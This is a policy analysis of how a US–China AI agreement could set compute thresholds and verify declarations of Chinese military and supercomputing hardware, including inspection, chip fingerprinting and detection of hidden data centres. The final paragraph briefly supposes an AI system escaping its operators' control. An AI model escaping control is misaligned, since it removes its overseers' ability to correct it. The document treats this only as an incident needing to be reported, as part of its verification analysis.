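*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI. Four set numerical thresholds, while the rest focus on verification and do not specify numbers. The strictest of the four with thresholds is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US research group which warns that AI far more capable than people could cause human extinction. The other three with thresholds are *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre, all from 2025.

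| Proposal | Training runs banned above | Training runs licensed or monitored above | Clusters licensed or monitored above | Clusters banned above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | | | |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | 16 H100s | |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^17 FLOP/s (100 H100s) | 10^19 FLOP/s (10,000 H100s) |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^18 FLOP/s (1,000 H100s) | 10^20 FLOP/s (100,000 H100s) |

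A ban on training runs above 10^27 FLOP would have allowed Grok 4, which took about half that, while a ban above 10^24 FLOP would have stopped DeepSeek's V3, which took roughly three times that.

A training threshold applies to a job rather than a building, so outsiders could not detect a large run on a machine they did not know about. Three of the four proposals therefore add a hardware threshold. Scher and colleagues chose 16 H100s partly because such a cluster would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. A declaration based on training runs alone would probably contain nothing from CAEP, because the training CAEP is likely to do would take less than 10^21 FLOP.

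Because an owner could split a cluster between two buildings, the MIRI draft treats chips as a single cluster if they share a site, if the links between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they are networked to work on the same job. Each government would have 120 days to submit a register of its clusters, giving the location, type and number of chips and how they are connected, and would update it at least every 90 days. Under a separate schedule in an appendix, monitoring would begin on the first day for clusters above 10,000 H100s, by day 10 for those above 1,000, by day 100 for those above 100, and over two years for the rest. For the smallest clusters, this schedule conflicts with the 120-day deadline, and the slower timetable seems more realistic.

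Power is simpler to measure. A US Senate bill, S.5054, would require disclosures from data centres with a power demand of 25 megawatts or more, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*. The bill concerns domestic tax breaks and transparency, but negotiators could borrow the idea. A supply of 25 megawatts is enough for about 18,000 H100s, including their servers and cooling. LineShine, at 42 megawatts, would exceed the threshold, while TaihuLight, at 15, would fall below it. But LineShine uses as much power as about 30,000 H100s and has the 16-bit speed of only 11,000. A power threshold would therefore make physics machines seem more capable at AI than they are, and more AI computing would fit under it each year as chips became more efficient.

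The fourth option is to go by operator, as the Entity List does. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls for a system to monitor the computing that participating countries use to develop military AI. Such a system would make sense only if governments first agreed which users count as military, which is hard to settle at a centre like Tianjin's, with about 6,000 clients.

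Another approach is to track nearly all chips instead of setting a threshold. Plan A, published in 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a US forecasting group, would have the United States and China jointly track 98.5 percent of chips at audited "whitesites" (*AI Futures Project Releases Plan A*, 2026). *AI 2040 Is a Governance Plan, Not a Forecast* notes that the plan is a recommendation, not a prediction. If the untracked 1.5 percent were spread evenly, China's share would be about 39,000 of its 2.6 million H100s. That many chips at one secret site could train a model with 10^26 FLOP in about three months, so the gap would be much more serious if it were one military data centre than if it were scattered university servers.

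### How the proposals treat military computing

The MIRI draft's article requiring governments to declare their clusters makes no exception for armed forces, so a military data centre with more than 16 H100s would go on the register. A separate article allows "differentiated" checks, which depend on how likely a site is to be used for AI and how sensitive it is for national security. Foreigners could have less physical access to the most sensitive sites.

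Scher and colleagues write that intelligence agencies and militaries may own clusters above the threshold that are unrelated to AI, and may not want them monitored. Scher and colleagues still want assurance that these sites are not doing dangerous AI work, and they admit that special treatment for the sites could harm the agreement if other countries saw it as unfair. China could reasonably suspect that the arrangement was designed for the Pentagon, and the United States could suspect that it was designed for NUDT.

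Koopmanschap and Barten assess only technical feasibility and set aside questions of sovereignty, so their comparison does not show how far a military exemption would weaken any of the eight proposals. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers a hypothetical cap on training compute signed by NATO members and China, and argues that governments are more likely to break an agreement that leaves them too little sovereignty. He lists military AI among the risks that signatories might want to reduce, along with human extinction, engineered pandemics and unemployment, and notes that they would have to agree on their reasons for the limit as well as on the limit itself.

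The compute a declaration needs to cover depends on its purpose. If negotiators mainly fear a superintelligent system, they can ignore small military models. If they want to restrain military AI, they need to include those models, and compute may be the wrong thing to measure. The researchers who want to monitor military computing hypothesise that greater computing power is more closely linked to greater risk in military systems than in AI generally, and they support compute limits only if research confirms this. NUDT's published work points the other way, since its battalion command agent and drone exercises need little hardware.

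### Two thresholds applied to the listed institutions

The table below applies a high line of 10,000 H100s and a low line of 16 to the listed institutions. The high line is the MIRI draft's first-day category and almost exactly the speed at which Miotti and colleagues would ban a cluster. For machines with only a 64-bit figure, 16-bit speed is estimated as four times that figure, which is right for LineShine and probably too high for older machines. "BIS 2015" refers to the claim about nuclear explosive activities on Tianhe machines, and "BIS 2021" to the shared sentence about military modernisation "and/or" weapons of mass destruction.

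| Machine and operator | Public evidence of size | Approximate size in H100s | Military use on record | Above 10,000? | Above 16? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine, Shenzhen centre | Full TOP500 entry | 11,000 | BIS 2021 | Yes, narrowly | Yes |
| OceanLight, Wuxi centre | Outside estimate | 6,000 | BIS 2021 | No | Yes |
| Tianhe Xingyi, Guangzhou centre | Outside estimates that differ 13-fold | 500 to 6,300 | BIS 2015, about an older machine | No | Yes |
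| Tianhe-3, planned for the Tianjin centre | Accounts of a peak near 1 exaFLOP/s | 4,000 | BIS 2015, about an older machine; alleged leak of weapons files | No | Yes |
| New-generation Tianhe, Changsha centre | Stated peak | 800 | BIS 2015, about an older machine | No | Yes |
| Zhengzhou centre's 2020 system | Stated peak | 400 | BIS 2021 | No | Yes |
| Sunway BlueLight, Jinan centre | TOP500 entries until 2018 | 3 | BIS 2021 | No | No |
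| CAEP's own computers | A few tenders | Unknown | Warhead design | Unknown | Probably |
| NUDT's own computers | A 12-petaFLOP/s prototype, location unconfirmed | Unknown; prototype about 50 | Military university | Unknown | Yes, if it has the prototype |

LineShine is above the high threshold when measured by its peak performance, but by its HPL-MxP score it would count as about 8,000 H100s and fall below it. No listed institution would then have a confirmed machine above the threshold. The outside estimates for Guangzhou and Tianjin are too rough to rule out a machine of LineShine's size, but none of them suggests one.

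Jinan's BlueLight is an old machine with the 16-bit speed of about three H100s, which puts it below even the MIRI draft's low threshold. Yet the draft gives "every supercomputer" as an example of a covered cluster. Jinan probably has newer equipment by now, which would remove the conflict in practice, but an agreement would need to specify whether it covers supercomputers below the threshold.

The computers used for the most secret work would fall below both thresholds. By the same conversion, the hundred ordinary servers that might handle much of CAEP's everyday warhead design would have less than half the 16-bit speed of one H100, or about a fortieth of the MIRI threshold. This may reassure China, since it could accept even a very low AI threshold without declaring such a cluster.

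### Why the Entity List is a first inventory but a poor boundary

The Entity List is a good place to start checking a Chinese declaration because it gives names and addresses. If China declared its large computers but left out the Wuxi center, it would have to explain what had happened to OceanLight, the supercomputer there.

The list works much less well as a definition of what China must declare. Its entries don't describe hardware. BIS listed the Shenzhen centre four years before LineShine was built, and the entry would be the same if the centre had no large computer. Some listed companies, such as the chip designer Phytium, matter because of what they design and may not operate a large machine. The centres also have thousands of civilian clients, so a declaration based on the list would cover a weather forecast on LineShine because of where it ran.

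An organisation can also change its registered address more easily than it can move a 40-megawatt computer hall. After BIS listed the server maker Inspur in 2023, Intel, IBM and other American firms resumed business with its subsidiaries, and one of these changed its registered address to a site about two kilometres from its parent, TechRepublic reported. The suspended Affiliates Rule would cover some similar cases.

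The most serious objection to tying a declaration to the Entity List may be political. A committee of US officials can add names by majority vote, so the United States could expand China's obligations at will. The list also covers only foreign organisations, so it would not specify what the United States had to declare. China is unlikely to sign an agreement with the list as an annex, though US negotiators could still use it privately to look for gaps in China's declaration.

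### State computing outside the list

Even on generous assumptions, the listed institutions account for under 4 percent of China's AI computing power, so most state AI computing must be elsewhere. It is often hard to tell whether the organizations that run it are listed. An organization missing from BIS's supercomputing notices might have been added in another notice, and whether a parent company is listed does not settle whether its subsidiaries are.

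| Body | Known size | Entity List status |
|---|---|---|
| Kunshan, Chengdu and Xi'an supercomputing centres | No official figures found | Not among the centres that BIS listed in 2015 and 2021; no later listing found |
| Shanghai Supercomputer Center, a public centre founded in 2000 | About 3.3 petaFLOP/s in 2020, or 13 H100s | Not among the centres that BIS listed in 2015 and 2021; no later listing found |
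| Peng Cheng Laboratory, a state-backed research institute in Shenzhen | Cloud Brain II, about 1 exaFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, or 1,000 H100s | Unconfirmed |
| National computing marketplace's node in Zhengzhou | 60,000 AI cards, perhaps 30,000 H100s | Sugon, which made the cards, is listed; operator unconfirmed |
| Provincial and city AI computing centres | No complete inventory found | Unconfirmed |
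| Clouds of the state telecoms companies | No breakdown found | Unconfirmed |
| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | Unknown | Listed in March 2025 |

The Zhengzhou node is the most important system in the table. By that rough estimate, it has nearly three times LineShine's 16-bit speed and is clearly above the high line. Sugon's entry restricts what exporters may send to Sugon, but it doesn't mention the node. BIS did list the national supercomputing centre in Zhengzhou, whose machine is about one seventy-fifth the size of the node.

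Ownership is no better a guide than Entity List status to which compute a declaration should cover. Maginfra, a server company registered in 2025, belongs to an asset manager run by the city government of Jinan. The Wire China, citing a Reuters report based on documents and unnamed sources, says Maginfra won a licence to buy Nvidia's H200 chips. Maginfra also signed a deal worth 1.1 billion yuan ($162 million) to supply IT equipment to an arm of the China Development Bank, a state lender. If the bank's arm leases the equipment to another organisation, the owner, operator and user could all be different.

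Chinese government bodies hold more than 10 percent of at least 17 of Nvidia's Chinese partner companies, according to The Wire China. A declaration limited to "state" computing would need a rule about how large a stake makes a company part of the state, and any cut-off would encourage owners to restructure. Checking declarations would also be difficult. The research organisation Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but could trace another 1.12 million only to China as a country, according to figures cited by Koopmanschap and Barten.

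The MIRI draft avoids the problem by covering every cluster in a country's jurisdiction, whoever owns it. This is the better approach, because a government would then declare a city's data centre, a telecoms company's cloud and an academy's cluster on the same form. It would report state control in the operator field, but would have to declare the cluster either way.

A declaration would also need to cover military buyers that neither this list of institutions nor a simple definition of state compute captures well. The Wire China found that Nvidia partners had won bids to supply subsidiaries of three of China's largest defence contractors, as well as buyers whose names Chinese officials had removed from the record. Only the Chinese government could add those unnamed buyers to an inventory.

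### Rented capacity

A military user could rent from a commercial cloud instead of owning a machine, much as defence bodies seem to have used the Tianjin centre if the alleged leak is genuine. There is no known public figure for how much commercial computing the Chinese armed forces rent. The procurement records that The Wire China and others studied mostly concern equipment, so they contain little information about rentals.

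A small share of a large site could be enough for a training run that the MIRI draft would ban. Suppose that Sugon's 100,000-card cluster equals about 50,000 H100s, as guessed above, and that an army laboratory rented 1 percent of it. At a third of peak speed, those 500 H100 equivalents could complete a 10^24 FLOP training run, the size at which the ban begins, in about 70 days. The cluster would appear in the declaration under almost any threshold, but the laboratory would not appear unless the operator had to name its customers.

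Only two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, those by Al Ramiah and colleagues and by Miotti and colleagues, include "know your customer" rules, which would require computing providers to establish who their clients are. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares this role with that of banks under financial regulation, and adds that an organisation running its own hardware passes through no such intermediary. Rented military computing is therefore in one respect easier to find than CAEP's own machines, because the provider has account and billing records. A front company could still hide the real customer, and a state-owned provider might not check its customers closely.

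Under the MIRI draft, each government declares the clusters within its own jurisdiction. Computing capacity that a Chinese state body rented in another country would therefore appear in that country's register, if that country had joined the agreement. China's declaration could omit this capacity and still be complete and accurate, so rentals abroad would need separate treatment.

### Every large machine, or only hardware suited to AI?

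The strongest reason to cover only AI hardware is that verifying an AI agreement requires little information about weather models and shock waves. A narrower scope means fewer sites to inspect and fewer military secrets at risk, and China might accept it more readily. It would also give BIS less information to use for further listings. The known machines at the listed centres make up such a small part of China's AI computing power that leaving them out would lose little today.

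But "AI hardware" is hard to define. Koopmanschap and Barten analyze only AI accelerators and leave CPUs and consumer graphics chips for further research. An agreement with the same scope would exempt LineShine, China's fastest supercomputer, because its processors are CPUs, even though researchers have already used it to train AI. The agreement would cover El Capitan, the leading US nuclear-weapons computer at Livermore, because it gets most of its speed from AMD accelerators. American negotiators would hardly accept declaring El Capitan while LineShine was exempt, and China would have a reason to build more machines like LineShine.

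Covering every large machine would avoid the argument about chip types. It would also give outsiders a fuller picture of who uses the state centres, which matters if negotiators care about military uses of AI or suspect that an operator could add AI chips later. But governments would have to report a great deal of computing with no bearing on advanced AI, including computers used mainly to maintain nuclear weapons, and both Washington and Beijing would resist. If the declaration measured size by 64-bit speed, as the TOP500 does, it could also include TaihuLight but miss an AI cluster with ten times its 16-bit speed.

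A better rule would count 16-bit speed from any kind of chip. Scher and colleagues lean this way. They write that no clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips, and would monitor any cluster above the threshold that its owner could configure to train or run AI. At a threshold of 1,000 H100s, where Aguirre would begin requiring licences, the rule would cover LineShine, OceanLight, Tianhe-3, the Zhengzhou node and probably Tianhe Xingyi. Peng Cheng's machine would be borderline, and Changsha's and the older Tianhe and Sunway machines would be exempt. One drawback of a threshold this low is that outsiders find undeclared sites much harder to spot below about 10,000 H100s.

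Any threshold would soon need to be lowered. According to Scher and colleagues, better algorithms have historically cut the computing needed to reach a given level of AI capability by a factor of three each year. A threshold of 10,000 H100s would therefore have to fall to about 1,100 after two years and 370 after three, by which time it would cover the current machines in Changsha and Zhengzhou. Their draft tries to slow this progress by restricting research on algorithms. Finke instead expects signatories to raise the cap on training in steps as they become satisfied that AI development is safe.

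None of these thresholds would cover a hundred-server cluster at CAEP. To include it, negotiators would have to name the academy, require a declaration regardless of the size of its machines, and offer the same for Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia. In an agreement on advanced AI, that would be a large concession for very little computing power. The reason to name CAEP and NUDT is that they might have large AI clusters, which nobody outside can rule out.

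## How could a declaration cover weapons and military sites?

Without learning what a Chinese weapons site's computers calculate, inspectors could probably confirm that the site is too small to train a leading AI model. Large military sites are harder to check because the same chips can do both permitted and forbidden work. To tell which they are doing, inspectors would need more access than China is known to have given foreigners at any such site. China has a mixed record of letting outsiders check computers, and nearly all of it concerns commercial buyers.

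### What China has let Americans check

In 1996 the US government stopped requiring licences for most computer sales to civilian buyers abroad. Several machines went without licences to Russian weapons laboratories and a Chinese military buyer. Congress then passed a law that made the Commerce Department visit every computer faster than about 2 billion operations per second that exporters sent to some 50 countries of concern from 18 November 1997. An H100 is about 17,000 times as fast as that threshold in double precision.

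*Export Controls* (1999), a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, reviewed the first year's visits. American exporters had sent China 191 such computers, and US officials had checked one, compared with just over half of the machines in the other countries. Chinese authorities refused visits to the 105 machines shipped before June 1998, citing sovereignty. That month, Commerce and China's foreign trade ministry agreed on a memorandum, not legally binding, that allowed visits under certain conditions. Of the machines shipped afterwards, 82 did not meet the conditions because the buyers had no end-user certificate from the Chinese government. That was partly an American failure, since US rules did not require exporters to obtain the certificates until February 1999.

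On a visit, officers recorded the computer's serial number and looked for upgrades. They also asked who could log in remotely and noted whether security seemed too strict for a commercial site. They could confirm where the machine was, but GAO warned that they learned much less about what it was used for. Commerce also complained that the visits would soon become impossible as computers got faster and cheaper. Within two years of the law, the administration had moved to more than triple the computer speed above which exporters had to give notice of a sale, whereas an AI threshold would have to be lowered.

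The two governments tried again in 2004. *The U.S.-China JCCT* (2004), an official fact sheet on a round of trade talks, describes a new "end-use visit understanding" with set procedures and a way to raise disputes. According to *China Cooperating on Verifying Technology Exports, Official Says* (2004), Kenneth Juster, then head of BIS, told reporters that October that the visits had met no resistance and found no diversions. Two years later the Bureau of Industry and Security (2006) still described "full implementation" as essential, which suggests that the understanding was not yet fully working. When Washington set up a separate scheme for trusted Chinese buyers, GAO found that Commerce had no agreement with China on visiting them. Commerce replied that it could rely on the 2004 understanding, whose text eWeek describes as classified.

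The largest change came in October 2022, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put 31 Chinese organisations on a warning list because it had been unable to complete checks on them, according to its *Revisions to the Unverified List* (2022). The same rule let BIS add a buyer to the Entity List if the buyer's government kept blocking checks. Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists* explains that buyers on the warning list had 60 days before this could happen. In December BIS took 26 Chinese organisations off the warning list after verifying them, and moved nine Russian ones to the Entity List because Russia had blocked the checks, according to its *Revisions to the Unverified List and the Entity List* (2022). Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Seeing 'Better' End-Use Checks in China* (2022) reported that Alan Estevez, then head of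 BIS, spoke of a "change in attitude" at China's commerce ministry.

Post-shipment checks in China and Hong Kong rose from 62 in fiscal year 2022 to 238 in 2023, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026). This increase is the clearest evidence that Beijing grants access when refusing it would quickly hurt Chinese companies, though BIS may also have asked for more checks.

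Even so, BIS arranged only 642 checks in five years, about one for every 14,600 shipments. The auditors found 99 of these still open in BIS's records, including 23 that nobody had carried out. After 13 checks that went badly, staff had not put the Chinese parties on an internal watch list. An inspectorate for AI computing could also win access and then fail to follow up.

End-use checks also reach the wrong places for this purpose, because they follow American goods. If BIS will not license a laboratory and it buys through resellers, officials have no shipment to visit there. China's commerce ministry, which arranges the checks, has no authority over the armed forces.

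In the mid-1990s, the US laboratories Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia began an exchange programme with scientists at CAEP and other Chinese nuclear institutes on subjects such as monitoring a test ban and guarding nuclear material. The work continued after CAEP was added to the Entity List in 1997, and in 1998 the two sides jointly demonstrated equipment for protecting nuclear material at a civilian institute in Beijing. The exchanges ended after a House committee chaired by Christopher Cox accused China in 1999 of stealing American warhead designs. They never gave either side inspection rights, but CAEP's scientists did discuss verification tools with foreign colleagues.

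### Five options, from least to most intrusive

The Central Military Commission would have to consent to almost any option that covers CAEP or NUDT. Civilian bodies could agree to much more at the supercomputing centres.

| Option | What outsiders would learn | What they would miss | Whose consent China would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| National total | Whether China's stated stock of chips fits estimates of supply | Where the chips are, and who uses them | Industry ministry; the commission for military chips |
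| Sites and sizes, without workloads | Location, power and number of chips at each site | What the chips do | The commission for CAEP and NUDT; the science ministry, local governments and universities for the centres |
| Signed statement that no large AI training takes place | A specific promise that a leak could disprove | Any breach that stays secret | The commission, or Xi as its chairman |
| Managed access | The hardware present on the day | Work done before and after the visit | The commission and the site's secrecy officials; the operator at a civilian centre |
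| Technical monitoring | A continuing record from chips or network links | Machines elsewhere | As for managed access, plus the engineers who maintain the machine |

China would give up little by declaring a national total, since its industry ministry already publishes one. The ministry has not said whether its figure includes military machines. Even if outsiders could estimate China's chip stock to within 5 percent, which would be very accurate, China could hide the equivalent of 130,000 H100s within that margin on a stock equal to 2.6 million. That would be enough for a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in about four and a half months.

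If China had declared the **sites and sizes** of its large computer halls, a hall missing from the list would be a breach in itself, and nobody would need to prove what it had computed. The military objection is that a list of halls is also a list of targets. Declaring sizes in bands would help a little, because "fewer than 1,000 H100s" is enough for most purposes and hides the exact figure. CAEP's location in Mianyang is already public, so its declaration would reveal little beyond its size.

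**A signed statement** is the option CAEP could most easily accept, because its likely AI training runs are at least a thousand times smaller than the lowest proposed threshold for a ban. It would give up nothing by promising not to train large models, but an institution that planned to cheat could sign just as easily. The promise should cover training done by or for the academy on any computer. Otherwise, CAEP could comply in Mianyang while training large models on rented computers elsewhere.

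A declaration's value depends on the risk that a false one will be exposed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) describes six layers of verification, three of which rely on people: whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. Interviews might work at a university-run centre, but an employee of a weapons laboratory who reported a breach to foreigners would risk prosecution for spying.

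**Managed access** means inspection in which the host may shield unrelated secrets. The model is the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, to which both China and the United States belong. Any member can demand a short-notice "challenge" inspection of a site in another member country. The host may remove papers, cover equipment, limit the analysis of samples to whether banned chemicals are present, and have inspectors choose a random share of the buildings to enter. No member has ever demanded a challenge inspection, so the most intrusive part of the model is untested in practice.

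The convention also lets the host cover its computers and log them off. Under a compute agreement, the machines would have to be uncovered, though their screens would stay off. Inspectors could count the servers, open some to identify the chips, trace the network cables and read the power meter without seeing any programs, files or users' names.

Inspectors would not have to open every server. If China declared a hall of 1,000 servers free of AI chips, but 50 of them secretly held eight H100s each, those 400 chips could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in about three months. If inspectors opened 60 servers at random, the chance of missing all 50 would be under 5 percent. If only 10 servers held hidden chips, inspectors would have to open about 260 for the same confidence.

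Sometimes the hardware alone is enough to rule out a violation. A hall with a 2-megawatt supply can run at most about 1,400 H100s, which would need nearly seven years for a run of 10^26 FLOP. Koopmanschap and Barten define a compute threshold as the amount above which a violation becomes possible, and below it inspectors don't need to know the workload. If the ban were set at 10^24 FLOP, however, the same hall could break the rule in 25 days, and counting chips would no longer rule out a violation.

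Physical inspection needs no new technology. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates it as deployable today, though labour-intensive and unable to monitor a site continuously. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that more access can often make up for verification technology that is not ready. That is reasonable for a commercial data centre, but a weapons laboratory would be extremely reluctant to grant access.

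**Technical monitoring** would check the computing itself. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips regularly store a fingerprint of the model they are training. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the model, and it changes if the model changes. An inspector would later read the records from a random sample of chips, and the operator would have to show that each fingerprint came from a declared training run, partly by repeating pieces of that run.

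This works best with chips designed for the purpose. Operators would have to add the feature to hardware already in use. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) raises the same difficulty for hardware-based checks in general. A scheme written for AI accelerators would also not fit LineShine's CPUs.

Monitors can also sit outside the chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device on the cable that connects a data centre to the outside world. It would capture traffic and keep evidence both governments could trust. A computer at CAEP might have no such cable if it is cut off from outside networks. Engineers would then have to put the device between the computer and the scientists' terminals, where the traffic could include warhead data. Neither government is likely to allow a foreign-designed device there, even one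 that stores only fingerprints.

The supercomputing centres are much better candidates because their outside users already log in over a network. Monitoring at a centre would also detect a job that CAEP or NUDT ran there, if the operator reported who owned the account.

### Testing a declaration from outside

Inspections and monitors work only at sites the host country has declared. Baker and colleagues therefore treat the search for undeclared computing as a separate task, including the search for hidden data centres and large, scattered collections of chips. Outsiders would have to do much of this without China's help, using what *Verification methods for international AI agreements* calls national technical means, such as satellites and intelligence on energy use, imports and payments. According to the paper, these are good at finding large installations but poor at detecting forbidden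 software or determined concealment.

Each source of evidence is useful for checking quantities of a different size. Suppose China declared that CAEP ran 5 megawatts of computers in Mianyang, including no more than 500 AI chips. Those chips would use about 0.7 megawatts, so ordinary servers would have to use the rest. Satellite images might show cooling equipment for far more than 5 megawatts, which would be a reason to doubt the declaration, but they could not distinguish one kind of server from another. Tenders for 2,000 AI chips would directly contradict the declaration. National estimates of chip supply would not help, because 500 chips are about 0.02 percent of China's stock.

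Suppose China had hidden 35,000 H100s at one military site, enough for a 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP. A new 49-megawatt building for them would need a substation and large cooling equipment, both visible from above. The operator could hide it better beside an aluminium smelter, which uses far more electricity, or in a row of commercial data centres. Infrared images can reveal waste heat, but not whose computers produced it. Direct grid readings would be more precise, but outsiders could get them only from Chinese power companies.

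Splitting the chips among 35 sites would cut each site's power draw to about 1.4 megawatts, which is normal for a laboratory or a large office building, so satellites would be of little use. However, long links between the sites would slow training, and the operator would still have to obtain the chips.

Chip supply is the only check that does not depend on finding a building. The calculation resembles a warehouse audit:

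chips in use = earlier stock + domestic production + imports, legal or smuggled − exports − chips scrapped

If China declared far fewer chips than the right-hand side gives, it would have to explain where the others were. Smuggled imports are hard to estimate, and so is domestic production, because Chinese chip firms have good reason to hide their output from BIS. A factory's count of finished chips would help most, but would also give Washington the information it needs to tighten its controls.

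The International Atomic Energy Agency checks declarations of uranium and plutonium by combining accounts of declared material with inspections, cameras, satellite images and environmental sampling, in which inspectors wipe surfaces and look for traces of undeclared work. Computing has no equivalent of environmental sampling. Unless a chip has stored a record of its work, examining it won't show whether it trained a forbidden model or forecast the weather.

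A government that sets out to hide a military site would choose an old building, buy through unnamed companies and connect the site to an existing power supply, which would defeat checks of satellite images, procurement records and power data at once. The chance that all three miss the site is therefore higher than the product of their separate chances. If each had an even chance of missing it, that product would be one in eight, which assumes that the checks fail independently.

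### The same rule for Livermore

Any rule for CAEP would also apply to the American weapons laboratories. Livermore's El Capitan has about 44,000 of AMD's MI300A chips. Each is nearly as fast as an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, which gives El Capitan about four times LineShine's peak speed for AI work. At a third of its own peak speed, El Capitan could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 80 days. No computer known to be at CAEP is anywhere near as fast.

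The United States would give up little under the less intrusive options, because El Capitan's location, chips and power use are already public through the TOP500. China would be disclosing something new, so Beijing could fairly call the exchange one-sided. The signed statement would be easier for China to accept. CAEP could probably promise never to train a large model, but the US laboratories might want to keep that option, having already installed a commercial language model at Los Alamos.

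Managed access would be hard for both countries. Chinese inspectors would enter the laboratory system that Congress accused China of stealing from in 1999, and US law tightly restricts what foreigners may learn about warhead design. The United States has resisted weaker demands. The US law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention allows the president to refuse an inspection on national security grounds. American negotiators who asked for access to Mianyang would have to give up a similar right of refusal or accept that China would want one too.

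Inspectors from third countries would reduce the risk of spying but not remove it. A more realistic bargain might require the two countries' weapons laboratories to declare only their sites and size bands, with a signed statement, and keep managed access for the supercomputing centres and for military data centres that do no nuclear work. El Capitan would be a difficult case even then, because China could reasonably ask why it should escape inspection when LineShine, a quarter as fast, would not.

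### Would monitoring equipment need a US licence?

The Entity List would restrict monitoring equipment if the equipment fell under US export rules and a listed body was a party to the transaction. The entries for CAEP and NUDT cover everything subject to those rules, so a camera or a power meter would need a licence just as a monitoring chip would. Officials would review applications with a presumption of denial.

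US rules already have an exception for equipment used in nuclear safeguards and in inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. An AI inspectorate would not qualify, and extending the exception to it would not be enough, because under the text in the Bureau of Industry and Security's 2022 rule, an exporter can use a licence exception for a listed body only if that body's entry allows it. The committee that decides on entries can modify one only by unanimous vote, so the Defense or Energy Department alone could block the change.

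A more promising precedent in the same rule lets companies share some low-level technology with listed bodies without a licence when they are developing technical standards together. BIS could write a similar clause for verification that covers every listed site at once.

Who owns the equipment may also matter. If an international inspectorate brought its own devices and kept control of them, it could argue that it, not CAEP, was the end user. Lawyers would probably want that in writing before any equipment was shipped to Mianyang. Equipment made without American technology would avoid the problem, but footnote 4 would still require a licence for certain foreign-made chips sent to NUDT and the seven centres.

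The device's design is easier to share than the device itself, because the export rules generally don't cover published information. Engineers could publish the designs and software, which China would want anyway to check that the equipment had no back door.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) granted only 16 new licences for companies on the Entity List between April and December 2025, for unusual cases such as closing down operations in sanctioned countries, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Exporters also have reason to be cautious because BIS fined the software firm Cadence $95 million in July 2025 for supplying chip-design tools to listed Chinese bodies, including NUDT.

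An administration that had signed a compute agreement could solve the licence problem with a new rule. The problem is more serious before an agreement, when American and Chinese engineers might want to test equipment at a listed centre to see whether monitoring works.

### The US–China dialogue

The two governments now have a forum where they could discuss such things, but neither has publicly proposed doing so. Their teams held "candid, in-depth and constructive" exchanges on AI during trade consultations in September, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Days later, Trump and Xi agreed at the White House on a continuing dialogue and a channel for warning each other of AI incidents, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence"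 dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that the US government named the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said they would meet by November.

On 10 November, Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said he expected the US and China to share good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The aims he listed did not include declarations of computing power.

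Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). In the vaguer Chinese account quoted there, Xi called for AI to remain under human control. Counting chips would not test this promise, because the software that recommends or launches an attack can run on a small server.

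In its summary of the meeting, China promised more cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Days earlier, Washington had tightened its restrictions on China's access to AI chips, and China's commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures. It is unclear whether the formal exchange due by November has taken place.

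EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen he opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, while Xi urged the United States and China to work together on its security risks. A two-country declaration would not be global regulation, but it would limit what American laboratories could keep private, and Trump has shown no interest in that. The dialogue also grew out of trade talks, and trade officials do not control the weapons laboratories at Livermore and Mianyang.

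Military computers may come up in the incident channel before they come up in negotiations. A warning that an AI system has escaped its operators' control is of limited use unless it includes where the system is running, which could be a military site on either side.
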